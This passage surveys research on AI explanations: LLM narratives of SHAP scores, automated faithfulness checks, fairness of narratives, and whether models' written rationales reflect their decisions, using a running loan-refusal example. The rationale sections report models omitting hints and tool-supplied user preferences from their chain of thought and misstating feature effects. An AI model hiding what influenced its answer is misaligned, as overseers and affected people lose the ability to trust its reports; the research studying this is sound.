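The generated samples were narratives that had already earned high grades. Adding samples improved the style but reduced accuracy somewhat, though Grader errors caused part of the drop. In one malware dataset, the handwritten samples used phrases such as "the larger file size". The Grader had no average sizes to compare with, so it gave narratives in that style 0 for accuracy. It also failed a correct narrative about a poisonous mushroom. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares the original Explingo with a version that has no samples and also reports substantial differences.

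### Checking rank, sign and value

A single accuracy grade doesn't show what is wrong with a narrative. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed a more specific check that later studies have adopted. A second language model reads the narrative without the SHAP table and records three things about each feature:

- *Rank*: its place in the order of importance, whichever way it pushed the prediction.
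- *Sign*: whether it raised or lowered the prediction.
- *Value*: the number the narrative gives for it, if there is one.

An ordinary program then compares these with the table and calculates, for each of the three,

accuracy = number correct / number extracted

To test the extraction, the researchers shuffled the scores in 60 tables before a language model wrote about them, and the check flagged all 60 narratives. It wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narratives written by people.

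For the loan refusal, the Shapley values in order of size are −0.39 for the missing job, +0.11 for credit history, −0.10 for debt and −0.06 for the co-signer. Here is how the check would treat four sentences in the bank's letter:

| Sentence | Table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your high debt was the second most important factor." | Credit history is second | Rank error |
| "Your long credit history counted against you." | Credit history has a positive score | Sign error |
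| "Your short credit history improved your chances." | Her credit history is long | Value error |
| "Having no steady job counted most against you, because people without one often move away." | The missing job has the largest score, and it is negative | No error |

The sign error is more serious than the rank error, because it could persuade the applicant to close her oldest account. The rank error is almost harmless, because the two scores differ by 0.01, yet it would count twice, once for each misplaced feature.

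In the main test, four language models wrote about 60 cases each. They got at least 96% of signs and values right, and between 82% and 98% of ranks. The researchers' own narratives were about as accurate. But the language models did much worse when the researchers reversed the signs and the order of the features in the tables. Between 15% and 31% of the signs in their narratives matched the original tables, which the models had never received. If they had copied the reversed tables correctly, almost none would have matched. For example, when a table showed that scoring goals hurt a team's chance of an award, the models often wrote that the goals had helped.

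This is a problem because people most need to hear about the odd scores. For example, if a language model had reversed the sign for missing birth dates in the child-welfare model, the screeners might never have found out that missing dates lowered a child's risk score.

### Causes that pass all three checks

The fourth sentence in the table passes even though the loan model contains nothing about moving away. "Because you have no income to pay us from" would also pass. The bank could send two applicants with identical records letters that give different causes for the same refusal, and both letters would get perfect scores.

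The language models don't add such causes by accident. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told them to suggest why each feature could have contributed. They call these suggestions assumptions, and place them outside faithfulness because the SHAP table offers nothing to check them against. They tried to judge them by perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is for a language model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

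Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the sentence, and each p is the probability the model assigns to one of them given those before it. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity fell for only five. But perplexity did not consistently rise when language models wrote from the reversed tables, probably because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any pattern.

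Even a perfect version of this test would measure only plausibility, because a likely statement about the world isn't evidence about the model. If the bank forbade the language model to suggest causes, it would gain little over a template except smoother sentences.

### Matching the table and being faithful to the model

The three checks assume that the table accurately describes the predictor. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state this assumption, but a reader who sees "100% faithful" could easily miss it.

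In the loan refusal, a language model given the original Shapley values would write that the applicant's credit history had partly made up for her missing job. Given the corrected values, which assign credit history 0, it would leave credit history out. Either letter could perfectly match the values it was based on and still fail a check against the other set.

Neither table shows that a job alone would have got her the loan. To check this claim in a letter, the bank has to rerun the loan model with the job feature changed, and none of the checks on narratives includes this step.

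### Sending errors back to the writer

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used the three checks to correct narratives as well as to score them. Their system gives language models separate roles and repeats the following cycle:

1. A Narrator writes a narrative about the four features with the largest SHAP scores.
2. An Evaluator extracts each feature's rank, sign and value, and a program compares them with the table. The Narrator learns which feature has which kind of error, but not the right answer.
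3. In some versions, a Critic looks up the right answer and adds instructions for correcting the error.
4. In some versions, a Coherence Agent suggests ways to make the text flow better.
5. The Narrator revises the narrative.

He and Martens started with 100 narratives from five datasets. To leave room for improvement, they chose the worst of four batches. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with at least one error changed as follows:

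| Version | At the start | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Evaluator and Critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Evaluator, Critic and Coherence Agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |

More detailed feedback made this model's results worse. One narrative listed the features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically", so the Evaluator ranked that feature second. The Critic's instructions were only to reorder the sentences, which were already in the right order, so the misleading phrase stayed. The extra feedback did help other language models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp still had 14 faulty narratives when it used the Evaluator alone, but only 5 when it also used the Critic.

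The Coherence Agent reduced the explanations' faithfulness the most. Its feedback was to group all the favourable factors together, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes to reverse a feature's effect to fit common sense. The text read better as a result, but rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860. The experiment shows that making an explanation more plausible can make it less faithful.

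Going from 30 faulty narratives to 3 is a large improvement, but the same language model wrote the narratives and looked for the errors. He and Martens inspected the narratives that the Evaluator rejected, not the much larger number it passed. Their formula also counts a missing value as correct, so a vague narrative can avoid value errors. The Evaluator is told to record the assumption behind each feature, but nothing in the system checks that assumption, so the letter about people moving away would pass without revision.

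### Narratives for doctors

In medicine, the added causes can come from a curated knowledge base. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital, using intensive-care records from an American database. They started with 18 features, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, and added information from SNOMED CT, a large ontology of medical terms.

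The additions improved all four types of predictor tested. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. It rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77 across the four types.

A language model writes the narrative from the SHAP scores, the patient's notes, related entries from the ontology, and a list of medical thresholds that the researchers took from published studies. An ordinary program writes the parts that list scores and values, a sensible way to prevent sign and value errors in those parts. The language model then interprets all of this information. In one example, it linked high urea nitrogen in the blood to cardiorenal syndrome, in which heart and kidney problems make each other worse. The predictor only received a number for urea nitrogen, and the SHAP score doesn't show whether anything like that syndrome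 affected the prediction, though a doctor might well agree with the link.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a different language model score the narratives and a plain-text version of the SHAP scores, from 0 to 1. They repeated this 30 times with the same patient data:

| Quality | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.82 |
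| Help in making sense of the case | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues call these measures "human-aligned", though no doctors did the scoring. Almost none of the gain was in faithfulness. By a separate count, the narratives gave the correct name, value and direction for 72% of the items they should have covered. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model kept adding outside information despite explicit rules against it.

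The narratives mentioned features that carried 94% of the relevant SHAP weight, but that figure excludes 32 numbers that give the predictor some of the information from SNOMED CT. These numbers have no individual meaning, and the researchers merged them into one unnamed factor for the narrative. The numbers helped the predictor, but a doctor reading the narrative would learn almost nothing about them.

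### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

If language models write what is typical instead of what the table contains, people with unusual records will get worse explanations. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether this affects some social groups more than others. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, covering loans, employment, school results and law-school admission. The predictors did not use protected attributes such as sex, race or age.

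Five language models wrote the narratives from prompts that gave the person's true attributes, left them out, or changed one and kept everything else the same. Changing one shows the effect of the stated attribute alone, and leaving them out shows which differences come from people's other circumstances.

The most common mistake in the narratives was presenting a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call a plausible falsehood. This accounted for 86% of sign errors. The two smallest language models made this mistake with more than half of the helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%.

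In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always improved the prediction. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, associating longer experience with stability. This level of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. The same error affected younger employees, and relabelling them as older made almost no difference. Hiding protected attributes can't prevent errors that depend on other features.

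Other differences did come from the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law-school applicants that race or gender had played no role, but only 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their figure fell to 10%. The assurance takes up space in a narrative limited to 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned about 15% of the less important features in their records when the prompt disclosed race, compared with 28% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about school results to boys than to girls, and its tone was just as cool toward girls whom the researchers had relabelled as boys.

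In one real case of an added cause, GPT-4o mini wrote to some students that their health had affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictor had not used it. It mentioned health to 28% of students in poorer health and 2% of the others, and nearly half of these mentions included the false claim. These explanations could still pass all three checks, because the students' health ratings were correct and the checks on rank and sign covered only the three features with the largest SHAP scores. The researchers noticed the claim because they had separately counted every mention of a protected attribute.

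The two most expensive language models showed no significant differences between groups when the prompt left out the attributes. With only 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could have gone undetected.

### Good narratives and the decisions they should help

Most of these studies measure the quality of the text. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether good narratives help a reader do anything better. Their predictor forecast a French household's electricity use one week ahead from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote a narrative for each of 60 weeks, using a method that had scored highly for quality in an earlier study.

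The same two language models also served as the readers, or judges, and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. The judges always received the forecast and the features, and in the comparisons below they also received the SHAP scores.

1. *Guessing the error.* The judge estimated how far off the forecast was: under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or more. The paper calls this forward simulation, although the judge already had the model's output and was guessing its accuracy.
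2. *Placebo.* The task was the same, but some judges received a narrative about a different week.
3. *Changed inputs.* The researchers altered the three most influential features, and the judge predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. This is a counterfactual simulation test.
4. *Learning.* The judge studied five solved weeks, with or without narratives, and then guessed the error for a new week that had none.
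5. *Unusual inputs.* The researchers made recent electricity use far too low for winter or too high for summer, and produced new forecasts, SHAP scores and narratives. The judge had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

| Experiment | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% (right week), 45.8% (wrong week) |
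| Changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learning | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Unusual inputs, normal weeks | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Unusual inputs, altered weeks | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that narratives make no difference. In the learning experiment, the results are compatible with anything from a modest loss to a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The first task may also have been close to impossible. Twenty-nine of the 60 forecasts were off by 5–15%, so a judge who always gave that answer would have scored 48%, more than the real judges scored under any condition in the first two experiments. A narrative about the SHAP scores and features can't reveal how wrong a forecast is if the scores and features themselves don't.

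Lukassen and colleagues conclude, mainly from the placebo experiment, that the presence of text raises confidence whatever its content. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.90 with one about the wrong week and 3.95 with the right one. The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the increase from the wrong narrative narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the placebo was a fluent account of the same household and predictor rather than empty text. In the first experiment, a narrative did not significantly raise confidence above the level reached with SHAP scores and performance figures.

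The result for unusual inputs is stronger. Judges with a narrative caught half as many unreliable forecasts as judges without one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also raised fewer false alarms about normal weeks (under 2%, down from 5%), so the narratives seem to have made them more trusting in general. That trust does harm only when something is wrong with the data. The narratives described the SHAP scores for the altered weeks as if nothing were unusual, so they could have passed every check on rank, sign and value. Lukassen and colleagues recommend a separate warning about unusual inputs, shown before the narrative.

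It is unknown how far these results apply to people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent prose would mislead people even more, but they tested two language models, both old by 2026, on one household's electricity data. Language models are also less reliable at checking numbers than at rating prose, and these tasks were mostly about numbers. Every judge had the SHAP scores, so the experiments measured what prose adds for a reader that can already process the table. In the loan survey by Martens and colleagues, people answered more questions correctly when they read a story in place of a plot that most of them had misunderstood. A refused loan applicant is more like those people than like the judges, but she would have no table to check the story against.

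## Models that write out their own reasoning

The bank could drop the points table and give the application to a language model, asking it for a decision and the reasons. The same model would then make the decision and explain it, whereas the narratives about SHAP scores came from language models that had no part in the decision. Researchers call a language model's explanation of its own output a rationale. A rationale looks like the line of reasoning that Doran and colleagues wanted machines to produce, but a model can write a sensible one that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

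### Before or after the answer

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it, including the instructions, the application and whatever it has already written. If it writes "refused" before its reasons, the reasons can't have affected the decision. The model only has to continue the text plausibly, and it might have written equally good reasons after "approved".

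If a model writes its reasons before its decision, it computes the decision from text that includes them, so they can affect it. Developers train current reasoning models to write a long rationale of this kind, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Writing the reasons first still doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. The model can also draw on the application directly, so it might write about the applicant's debt and then refuse her because of her postcode. Or the postcode might affect which reasons the model writes down, in which case the refusal would follow from those reasons, but they would leave out the postcode's influence.

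The first problem is easier to test for. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes two tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. One makes a model answer before its rationale is complete, and the other removes some of the steps. If the answer stays the same, the missing text made no difference. But *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, reports that simple versions of such tests exaggerate how much the reasoning matters, because disrupting its format can change some answers. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler text separates the effect of the content from that of the format. The study found that the content had a modest but reliable influence.

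*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link, across datasets and models, between whether an answer is correct and whether its rationale is faithful. However, models tended to be less certain about the answers that the paper measured as less faithful.

### Influences that rationales leave out

Researchers test whether a rationale omits something by adding an influence to the model's input and checking whether the rationale mentions it. In the loan case, they could add a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model approves the application without the note and refuses it with the note, a faithful rationale should mention the note. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often explained answers changed by an added influence without mentioning that influence. A 2025 study of reasoning models found that they mentioned their reliance on a hint less than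 20% of the time.

Newer results are better on average but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The rationales acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these answers, with rates by model ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how acknowledgments are counted. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's rate was 81.0% when a language model judged the rationales and 71.9% under a second method.

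A rationale can mention an influence without revealing that it affected the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, therefore looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer. They wrote 5,000 prompts containing signs of a user's preference, such as political views in a question about a county vote on resettling refugees. Some prompts summarised the preference and others included raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The material appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as if the model had looked it up. They measured

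unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose rationale records the decision to follow it)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their rationales don't record the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool than in the user's message. The difference between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also adopted a preference without recording it more often when it came through a tool, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 points. Some of the unrecorded matches may be coincidences, because each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases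 where the model had taken no firm position without the cue.

This matters for a bank whose model looks up an applicant's file. An old email in the file showing a loan officer's dislike of self-employed borrowers could influence the decision, and these models were least likely to mention that kind of influence in their written reasoning.

### Testing explanations on ordinary prompts

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in mostly real conversations and then searched for its causes, whereas planted hints test for one influence that the researchers already know about. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. After an investigating program renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared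 in 1 of 30. This showed that the names had misled the model, without relying on anything the model wrote about itself.

An investigation consists of 5 to 15 such edits and costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes a reader could not easily predict from the visible rationale, including cases of unfaithful reasoning with no planted hint. They also cite a warning about methods that do well on hint tests, since one training method gained 35 percentage points on such a test but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

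They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on a source of prompts they had not seen in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. A bank with access to its model doesn't need such predictions, because it can change "no steady job" to "steady job" and run the application 30 times. An applicant who has only a letter can't do this.

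### Stated rules and actual predictions

Tables of features allow a more direct test, because a researcher can apply the rule a model states and see what it predicts. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) describes such a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 artificial tasks with two features each. The model received 60 labelled points in a pattern such as a spiral or a checkerboard, and had to label a grid of 400 points and explain the rule it had used. The researchers then drew the regions that the stated rule would produce.

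They judged by eye that both the predictions and the rule matched the true pattern in 6 of the 20 tasks. In 4 tasks the predictions largely matched it but the rule did not, and in 10 neither did. The stated rule was therefore wrong about the data in 14 tasks, but that doesn't mean it was wrong about the model in all of them. The 4 mixed cases are the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness, because a rule with the wrong boundary can't have produced predictions with roughly the right one. In the other 10, the rule and the predictions could have been wrong in the same way, and these counts don't show how often they were.

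The rules may have failed because the language model was labeling points by comparing them with nearby known points. On these tasks, its labels agreed 91% of the time with those of a method that copies the label of the nearest known point. Such a method does not use a short rule for the overall pattern. If the model worked similarly, a sentence about circles or diagonals would have described the pattern rather than how the model chose its labels.

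When Garnelo and Czarnecki compared nine methods on real datasets, the language model was the only one whose accuracy fell as they added features. With 16 or more features, it usually did no better than always choosing the most common class. It could find and copy the right column from among 60, so the difficulty wasn't in reading the table. But the model had to answer in one pass without tools. With tools, it could have written a program to fit an ordinary classifier, which an analyst could then have explained.

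*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) instead compared models' statements with attributions. Four small open models estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay or a financial licence would lapse. The researchers calculated SHAP scores for 250 cases in each dataset. They called a feature's effect positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP scores was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. They also asked each model whether the feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact.

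The best model, Gemma-2-9B, gave the matching answer for 57.2% of features on average when it also had to give a reason. The worst, Qwen-2.5-7B, matched 25.0% when it gave no reason. Guessing would match about 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to words in the feature names, such as "profit", and suggest hiding the names to test this.

This is weaker evidence about rationales than it seems. The model was asked about a named feature's impact on the task without being shown any of its own decisions, so it could reasonably have answered about borrowers rather than about itself. The models' predictions were also poor, with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67 on the loan data (guessing gives 0.5), so there was little consistent behaviour to describe.

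### Training a model to reason along a path

If models don't reliably describe their own decisions, developers can try to train them to decide through reasons that someone else has supplied. Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSS*, take the reasons from a decision tree:

1. They train a decision tree on a table of past cases, such as home-loan applications.
2. For each case that the tree predicts correctly, they take the path from the first question to the decision. A tree for the small loan model might give "no steady job, high debt, refused".
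3. They give GPT-4.1 the features, the path and the correct answer. It writes one step for each condition, in order, stating the fact and what it implies. It may not add features or mention that there is a tree. It then weighs the conditions for and against the answer before giving it.
4. They create extra cases by changing features at random without leaving the path. For "no steady job, high debt", they could vary the credit history and the co-signer. They also replace some features that are not on the path with "unknown". The answer stays the same, and GPT-4.1 writes reasoning for the new case.
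5. They fine-tune a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to produce the reasoning and the answer from the features alone. The finished model no longer uses the tree.

The facts in each step come from the tree, and GPT-4.1 interprets them using background knowledge. For example, "no steady job" would be on the tree's path, and GPT-4.1 would add "so her income may be irregular." This knowledge affects predictions as well as wording. When Yi and colleagues replaced the feature names with labels such as "Feature A" and banned any interpretation, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the tree. With the names and interpretations, it did better on all five datasets. Its accuracy was 82.8% on home loans, compared with 78.5% for the tree, and 85.7% on diabetes, compared with 76.6%. These two datasets had only 62 and 77 test cases per run, so the larger gain amounts to about seven patients.

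Yi and colleagues measured the quality of the reasoning in three ways:

- *Hallucination* is the share of steps that mention a feature the case doesn't have, give a wrong value or make a false comparison, such as "31 is less than 26.5".
- *Sufficiency* means that the features in the rationale are enough for the prediction. The researchers replace one to four features that it does not mention with "unknown", run the model again and check that accuracy stays about the same.
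- *Necessity* means that the model needs the features in the rationale. They replace one to four of those instead, and accuracy should fall.

The models never invented a feature or a value, but 0.2% to 1.8% of their steps contained a false comparison. Hiding the features they mentioned reduced accuracy sharply, while hiding the others made little difference. The tree's paths were important for this result. When GPT-4.1 wrote the training reasoning without them, the resulting model mentioned an average of 14 of the 25 features in a dataset on Alzheimer's disease. Hiding those features had little effect on its accuracy, sometimes less than hiding the features it had left out.

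These tests are better than asking people whether the reasoning sounds right, because they change the input and observe the model. They are biased, though, because step 4 teaches the model to cope with "unknown" in features off the path but not in features on it, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from unfamiliar inputs. Yi and colleagues found the same pattern on two datasets when they left out step 4, so unfamiliar inputs probably don't explain the whole effect. Sufficiency here is also weaker than what a sufficient reason guarantees, because Yi and colleagues measured only average accuracy with a few features hidden.

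Neither test shows that the model used the features in the way it described. For example, the tree wrongly predicted "non-diabetic" for a 23-year-old patient with high glucose, severe obesity, a family history of diabetes and high blood pressure. The fine-tuned model listed the same five conditions as the tree's path, in the same order, but correctly concluded "diabetic".

Yi and colleagues present the case as an example of medical knowledge correcting the tree, and the prediction did improve. But if the same list of conditions can lead to either answer, the list alone doesn't explain the answer. The difference came from how the model weighed the conditions, and the paragraph it wrote about that weighing is an ordinary rationale with no path to check it against.

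### Reasons written for a known answer

*TLRD* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also has a large model write reasoning for a smaller one to learn, but doesn't use a tree. For each past case, the large model receives the true answer, statistics for each class and 16 similar cases. It then explains in three parts why the answer is plausible: what the features suggest by common sense, how they compare with the statistics, and how they are like or unlike those of the similar cases. The small model learns to write all three parts from the features alone.

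Its rationales can therefore include statistics that it has to reproduce from training. A small model's rationale for one loan applicant included the statistic that 77.8% of defaulters had submitted a certain document, compared with 70.4% of other borrowers. In 300 rationales for the same loan dataset, only 2 of about 18,300 cited numbers were wrong.

The small models still predicted less well than the best ordinary methods on most of the datasets. On the loan data, Liang and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most defaulters and raises few false alarms. Qwen3-8B, one of the small models, improved from 20.4 to 26.3 out of 100, but XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 29.8.

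To check that the reasoning supported the answer, Liang and colleagues removed the conclusion and asked GPT-5.5 to infer it from the rest. GPT-5.5 chose the small model's answer in 97% to 100% of cases. This shows that the rationales are coherent, but a one-sided argument written to fit an answer would pass too. None of their tests changed a feature and checked whether the prediction changed with it, as the necessity test does.

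One reason for doubt is that nearly identical loan applicants, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1, can have different outcomes, as Liang and colleagues report. The large model then has to explain why one was likely to default and the other to repay. Both explanations can cite correct statistics, and the small model learns from both. The tree in ReSS partly avoids this problem, because applicants on the same path get the same prediction and Yi and colleagues discard the cases where that prediction is wrong.

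### Rules and formal axioms

Another way to discipline a rationale is to require a stricter form. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, showed four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, a few labelled pictures and asked them to classify a new one. The models gave the label alone or with one of four kinds of explanation:

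- a short explanation in prose
- a list of visible features
- if-then rules drawn from the examples, with a check of which rule the picture satisfies
- axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining concepts. The model defines each class by its visual features, records which ones the picture has and derives the class.

The models' average accuracy fell from 93.8% when they gave no explanation to 90.1% when they explained their decisions with axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that deciding and explaining together is harder than deciding alone, but most of the fall came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average for the other three fell by less than one point, and one of them improved slightly.

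The quality of the explanations fell more clearly. A separate language model scored them from 1 to 5. Axioms scored 2.31 for covering the important things in the picture, compared with 3.62 to 3.70 for the other forms, and 2.97 for logical coherence, compared with 4.72 to 4.89. The models could imitate the notation but often failed to include relevant evidence. If-then rules did much better and scored highest for specific detail and for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the alternatives.

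With formal axioms, a program can check whether the conclusion follows from them. Such a check would catch an invalid argument, but it couldn't show that the neural network used that argument to classify the picture.

### Which explanations help predict the model

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared rationales with attributions on the same counterfactual simulation test. The task was question answering, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the model's behaviour. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and a model could decline to answer them.

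For each pair, one of three small models answered both questions. GPT-5-mini saw the passage, the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and predicted the model's second answer. It then predicted again with an explanation of the first answer. The score for an explanation is

gain = predictions that match the model's answer with the explanation − matches without it

Hong and Roth tested six kinds of explanation. To get attributions, they altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the answer. A template then named the most influential sentence, the most influential word or both. In a fourth version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose. The last two were rationales by the answering model itself, one written step by step before the answer and one written after it. These are the gains in exact matches, in percentage points:

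| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step rationale | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template with a sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with a sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template with a word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Naming a single word gave too little context to help. The plain template naming one sentence did far better than fluent prose based on the same kind of evidence, so fluent wording did not make an attribution more useful. Naming three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The ranking was similar when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader of Llama's explanations, with gains of 17.9 points for step-by-step rationales and 0.6 for fluent rewriting.

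The large gap between the two kinds of rationale fits the idea that reasons written before an answer are more closely connected to the answer. But Hong and Roth asked for full reasoning before the answer and a concise explanation after it, so the gap could also come from how much information each rationale contained.

GPT-5-mini then had to predict one model's decisions using a different model's rationale. A rationale that helps only by revealing how its own model works should be useless for this. Llama's step-by-step rationales raised matches by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Those two models' own rationales had raised matches by an average of 20.3 points, only about 2 points more.

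Most of the help therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, or about habits that the three models share. In one example, the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a founding date for the Eastern office. When given a rationale that included this detail about the passage, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The rationale corrected GPT-5-mini's reading of the passage, and anyone who had read the passage carefully could have written it.

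A loan rationale could score well in the same way. The statement "Borrowers without a regular income often miss payments" would help a reader predict almost any lender's decisions. To measure how much of the gain is specific to this bank's model, an analyst could repeat the test with a rationale from another bank's model and see how much of the gain remains.

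## What readers can follow, and whether it improves their decisions

Hong and Roth used a language model as the reader in their test, and a language model can keep a whole passage and a long rationale available at once. But a person who has been refused a loan has limited memory and time, and her own reason for asking. Even a faithful explanation can be unhelpful to her if it answers a question she didn't ask or takes more effort to follow than it is worth.

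### What people expect of an explanation

Eiter and colleagues report that Miller argued in a 2019 review that a plain "why?" is a poor basis for an explanation, and that explainers should treat the question as "Why X and not Y?" The answer depends on Y. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, the simplest answer is that she has no steady job. But she might ask why it refused her and approved her neighbour. He has no steady job either, but he has the other three features. She shares his long credit history, so the answer is her debt and her lack of a co-signer.

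*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) lists other qualities that philosophers have found in good explanations. Such explanations serve the listener's purposes, fit what the listener already knows, cite few causes, pick out relationships that would hold in other circumstances, and use the right level of detail. For example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she was in Rome. Her answer is good if Bob can work out that it was sunny there, but poor if he already knew about the trip or knows that it rained in Rome all week.

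Telling the loan applicant "You have no steady job" could disappoint her in the same way, because she already knows that. She doesn't know that a job is worth 3 of the 5 points she needs. Harding and colleagues describe a similar case in which a house burns down. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but he doesn't know whether either one causes fires. He has a thatched roof himself and is wondering whether to replace it, so he needs to learn how the roof and the drought are connected to fires.

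### Usefulness and effort

Harding and colleagues don't treat these qualities as separate rules. They try to derive them all from a model of a conversation between a speaker and a listener:

1. The listener starts with a set of situations he considers possible, each with a probability. Bob knows that either Roman sunshine or a tanning salon could have tanned Alice, which leaves him with five possible combinations of trip, weather and salon.
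2. When Alice says "because I was in Rome", he keeps only the situations in which being in Rome contributed to the tan. Two remain, and it was sunny in both, so he has also learned about the weather.
3. He chooses an action based on his new beliefs and gets a reward that depends on the real situation.
4. Alice anticipates all this and chooses her words accordingly.

The probability that the speaker chooses a message m is proportional to

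exp(β × [usefulness of m − cost of m])

Usefulness is the reward she expects the listener to get after hearing m. Cost covers the effort of producing and understanding it, and β controls how reliably she picks the best message. Harding and colleagues then add a listener who also considers why she chose those words. They define the quality of an explanation as

goodness = listener's expected reward with the explanation − expected reward without it

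The loan refusal shows how an explanation's value can be negative. Suppose the applicant has time to fix one thing this year, and her reward is 1 if the bank then approves her and 0 if it doesn't. Without an explanation, she picks at random among finding a steady job, paying off her debt and getting a co-signer. Only the job would be enough, so her expected reward is 1/3. If the bank says it refused her because she has no steady job, and she then finds one, the explanation is worth 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If the bank instead blames her debt, she pays it off and reaches 4 points, but the bank refuses her again, so that explanation is worth 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

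Both letters are true under Harding and colleagues' broad definition of a cause, because clearing the debt would have changed the decision if the applicant had also had a co-signer. But a reader who trusts the bank to be helpful will assume that it mentioned the debt because that is what needs fixing.

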